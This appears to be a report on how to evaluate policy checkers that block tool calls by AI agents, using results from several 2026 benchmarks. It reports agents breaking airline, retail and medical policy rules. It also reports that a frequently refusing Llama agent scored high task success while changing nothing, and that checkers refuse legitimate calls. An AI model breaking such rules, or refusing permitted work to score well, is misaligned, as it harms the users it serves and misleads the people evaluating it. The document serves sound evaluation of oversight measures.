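A working checker blocks every payment that its own rule forbids, so the test was certain to find zero forbidden payments let through. Soteria's 100% conformance is likewise what any working monitor would score, because the monitor is scored against the same rules it enforces. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected some badly encoded rules and added missing ones. A monitor enforcing the uncorrected rules would also have scored 100% against them. The score is still worth checking, since anything lower would reveal a bug in the monitor.

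Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, wrote guardrails in ordinary code for three benchmarks. They state that runs with the guardrails have zero violations "by construction", so they counted violations only in runs without them. One of the benchmarks, CAR-bench, tests a voice assistant in a car and has its own measure of policy compliance, based partly on a language model's judgment. On that measure, compliance rose from 83% to 97% with the guardrails. This is better evidence that the guardrails work than the zero violations, because the guardrails don't determine the CAR-bench score.

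Researchers who test a checker often have to write the scoring rules themselves, because few benchmarks include precise ones. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found only seven with rules precise enough to check. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

Yu and colleagues scored NOMOS with hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, which they kept separate from the rules NOMOS had translated. Separate rules can still share a mistake when one team writes both sets, and the hand-written rules also contain NOMOS's mistaken ban on cabin upgrades. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of NOMOS's airline refusals, including at least four that were wrong.

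The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 calls, and it disagreed with the hand-written rules on 77. Checking the transcripts showed that Claude had the facts wrong in 30 of these cases. Another 43 depended on how to interpret the policy, three were violations the hand-written rules had missed, and one stayed unresolved. After the researchers added two retail rules to cover the misses, NOMOS's violation rate in retail rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behavior was the same. Readers comparing published violation rates therefore need to know which rules produced them.

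### What a falling percentage can hide

The main results for NOMOS on *τ²-Bench* are below. A "write" is a call to a tool that changes something, such as a booking.

| | Airline, no checker | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no checker | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Writes | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Writes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
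| Writes that obeyed the rules | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made a third as many writes with NOMOS as without it. NOMOS refused 226 attempts, which never ran and so aren't counted in the 116 writes. The two airline percentages are therefore based on very different numbers of writes, and a reader might suspect that the agent stopped working.

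For the airline, the agent made 119 rule-abiding writes without NOMOS and 113 with it, so nearly all of the drop in writes consists of forbidden ones. In retail, the number of rule-abiding writes went up. Counting violations per run avoids a changing denominator, and this figure fell from 0.94 to 0.01 for the airline and from 0.41 to 0.09 in retail.

The size of the improvement depends on the interpretation of the clause about customer confirmation. The rates in the table are based on requiring a separate "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%.

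With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent did become much less active. Its airline writes dropped from 413 to 28, and its compliant writes from 54 to 26. Yet its task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 runs). With only 28 writes in total, at least 89 of those successful runs changed nothing in the database. Some customers in the airline suite ask for things the policy forbids, and the agent is supposed to refuse them. An agent that refuses often can therefore score well, so the firm should make sure that most of its own test tasks require a payment.

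Llama's violation rate is also uncertain because it made only 28 writes. Two of them broke a rule, a rate of 7.1% with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 23%.

### Legitimate calls that the checker refuses

A refusal may only delay a legitimate call. For example, a checker may refuse a payment that needs the owner's approval, then allow it after the agent asks her and she approves. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents under conversational attack, separates such delays from lasting refusals. One defense it tests, Policy-Guard, refuses a call until the agent has completed the steps on a checklist, such as getting the user's confirmation. In 1,242 runs without an attack, Policy-Guard refused 374 calls.

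| Refused call | Number | Over-blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| The task didn't authorize it | 52 | no |
| Authorized, and allowed later in the run | 175 | no, but it caused a delay |
| Authorized, and never allowed | 147 | yes |

The 147 lasting refusals occurred in 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. Across all runs without an attack, failures rose from 91 with no defense to 174 with Policy-Guard. Another defense in the same test refused far fewer calls, and all of its refusals were correct. Counting refusals is not enough to find this difference, because someone also has to label each refused call as authorized or not. For the firm, that means listing the correct payments for each test task in advance.

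The firm can then calculate the share of legitimate payments that never go through, which measures the harm to the business. It can also calculate the share of each rule's refusals that are wrong, which helps identify which rule to fix. The baggage check, for example, was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals.

### A high block rate on medical records

In MedAgentBench, an agent works with electronic medical records, looking up patients and ordering medication. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to write one with 88 rules. They judged 57 of these to be real requirements on the agent and found that code could enforce 34 of those. They wrote guardrails for 23 by hand. The benchmark already enforced one of the other 11, and the researchers lacked the medical knowledge needed for the remaining ten, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

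In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to cover more of the policy automatically. Their system, built at the company Sondera, uses a language model to translate the policy into Cedar rules, and Cedar's analyzer and a second model check each draft. They added some rules from the code of Hong and colleagues' guardrails. They then replayed recorded runs through the finished rules and counted those in which Cedar would have blocked an action. The table covers the runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record.

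| Recorded runs | Tried to write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, agent sends raw web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Ordinary tasks, separate tool for each kind of request | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Ordinary tasks, same tools plus the hand-written guardrails | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |
| Tasks designed to provoke a violation, all three set-ups | 99 | 99 (100%) |

In the first three rows, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs that attempted a write on ordinary tasks. That would be alarming if the block rate measured usefulness, because none of these tasks tries to provoke a violation. The rules also blocked all 99 runs that attempted a write on adversarial tasks. A rule that banned all writing would have scored 100% on both, so the block rate can't show whether the rules distinguish good writes from bad ones. Mondl and colleagues present it as a measure of coverage, meaning how much of the written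 policy the Cedar rules enforce. They didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules.

Much of the blocking comes from the policy's requirement that the user confirm each write. Before any write, the agent must restate which patient it means, and the user must then confirm. The translation contains two rules for this, one from the clause about identifying the patient and one from the clause about confirming the write. Both rules test the same recorded fact, so they fired together. Each fired 416 times, more than any other rule.

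Blocking an unconfirmed write is correct under the policy. A live agent might then ask the user and try again, but a replay can't show that. Some of the blocks may also be mistakes, because Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs made under the hand-written guardrails, which had their own procedure for obtaining the user's confirmation. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the blocked writes were legitimate.

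In live runs with the same set of tools, GPT-5 completed 59% of the ordinary tasks without the 23 hand-written guardrails and 67% with them. The Cedar rules cover more of the policy, but there is better evidence that the hand-written guardrails are usable. Finding out whether the Cedar rules are usable would require running an agent under them and counting the writes that eventually go through.

### Tasks completed

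Raw task success can hide violations, because a benchmark may accept a run in which the agent broke a rule along the way. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted the runs that succeeded without a violation. Here is the calculation for retail:

| | No checker | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 456 | 456 |
| Completed the task | 239 (52.4%) | 229 (50.2%) |
| Completed it but broke a rule | 52 | 11 |
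| Completed it without breaking a rule | 187 (41.0%) | 218 (47.8%) |

In retail, raw success was slightly lower with NOMOS, though the difference could be chance. Success without violations rose by almost seven points, but most of that gain disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes, because the rate without NOMOS is then 47.1%. In the airline domain, success without violations rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, and the gain holds whether or not one confirmation can cover several changes.

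A checker can raise task success even though it only removes options. The clearest evidence is from Reddy and colleagues, whose four simple checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. The airline's tools don't reject forbidden changes. In 78% of the failures the researchers observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. When a check blocks a forbidden change, the database stays intact and the agent learns that something is wrong, so it can still find a permitted way to finish.

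The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which the checks refused at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The size of the gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The same checks added 30 percentage points on eight tasks picked because they were rich in this kind of failure, compared with 12 across all 50. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the four rules in the prompt would have worked as well.

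GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, is more than two years old and much weaker than current models. A better model breaks fewer rules, so a checker has less to correct. Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which is about a year old. The checks blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat the test, and the confidence interval for the increase only just excludes zero. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, Hong and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5. Neither increase was statistically significant.

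Newer evidence is less favorable. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested several models on *τ²-Bench* with and without a checker that compares their calls with a policy written in Lean. Average success was 72.7% without the checker, 70.9% when the checker explained its refusals and 68.9% when it didn't. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. The effect ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for the small Qwen3.5-2B to a loss of 6.5 points for the larger Qwen3.8-27B. Blocking probably helps most when a model often breaks rules and each violation would spoil the task. The firm shouldn't count on a gain with a strong model, and it should repeat the test when it changes models.

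### Consistency over repeated trials

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same tasks each time or at random. Suppose two agents try ten of the firm's tasks five times each.

| | Results on the ten tasks | One trial succeeds | Three trials all succeed | Five trials all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | six tasks solved every time, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
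| Agent B | every task solved three times out of five | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The last three columns show pass^k for k = 1, 3 and 5. Agent A is easier to work with because the owner can learn which four jobs to do herself, whereas any payment might go wrong with Agent B.

Checkers seem to help more with consistency than with average success. In Reddy and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini's success fell from 29.6% for one trial to 8.0% for five without the checks, and from 42.0% to 26.0% with them. The airline agent's success fell from 39.2% to 20.0% without a checker, and from 47.6% to 32.0% with NOMOS. A fixed check blocks the same forbidden call every time, which removes one source of variation between trials. Some variation remains because the model still decides what to do after a call is blocked.

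### Delay and cost

Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with their own version of a checker in which a language model reads the conversation and judges each write.

| Airline, 250 runs | No checker | NOMOS | Language model as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per run | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |
| Model calls made by the checker | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Five trials all succeed | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |

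The two checkers' success rates don't differ significantly. But the judge's five-trial figure dropped to 16.0% when the researchers used a local model, so the quality of this kind of checker depends on the model it uses.

A NOMOS decision takes about three microseconds, so almost all of the extra 1.2 seconds per run presumably comes from the additional steps the agent takes after a refusal. A test should therefore time the whole task as well as the decision. It should also count how often the agent has to wait for a person, because an hour's wait for the owner to approve a payment would matter far more than the checker's speed.

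Preparation also costs money. Translating the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with a commercial model, but people first had to write the conditions that the rules could use. A single benchmark run cost Hong and colleagues about $80, so testing with five runs with the checker and five without would cost about $800. The firm would have to pay this again after each change of model or policy.
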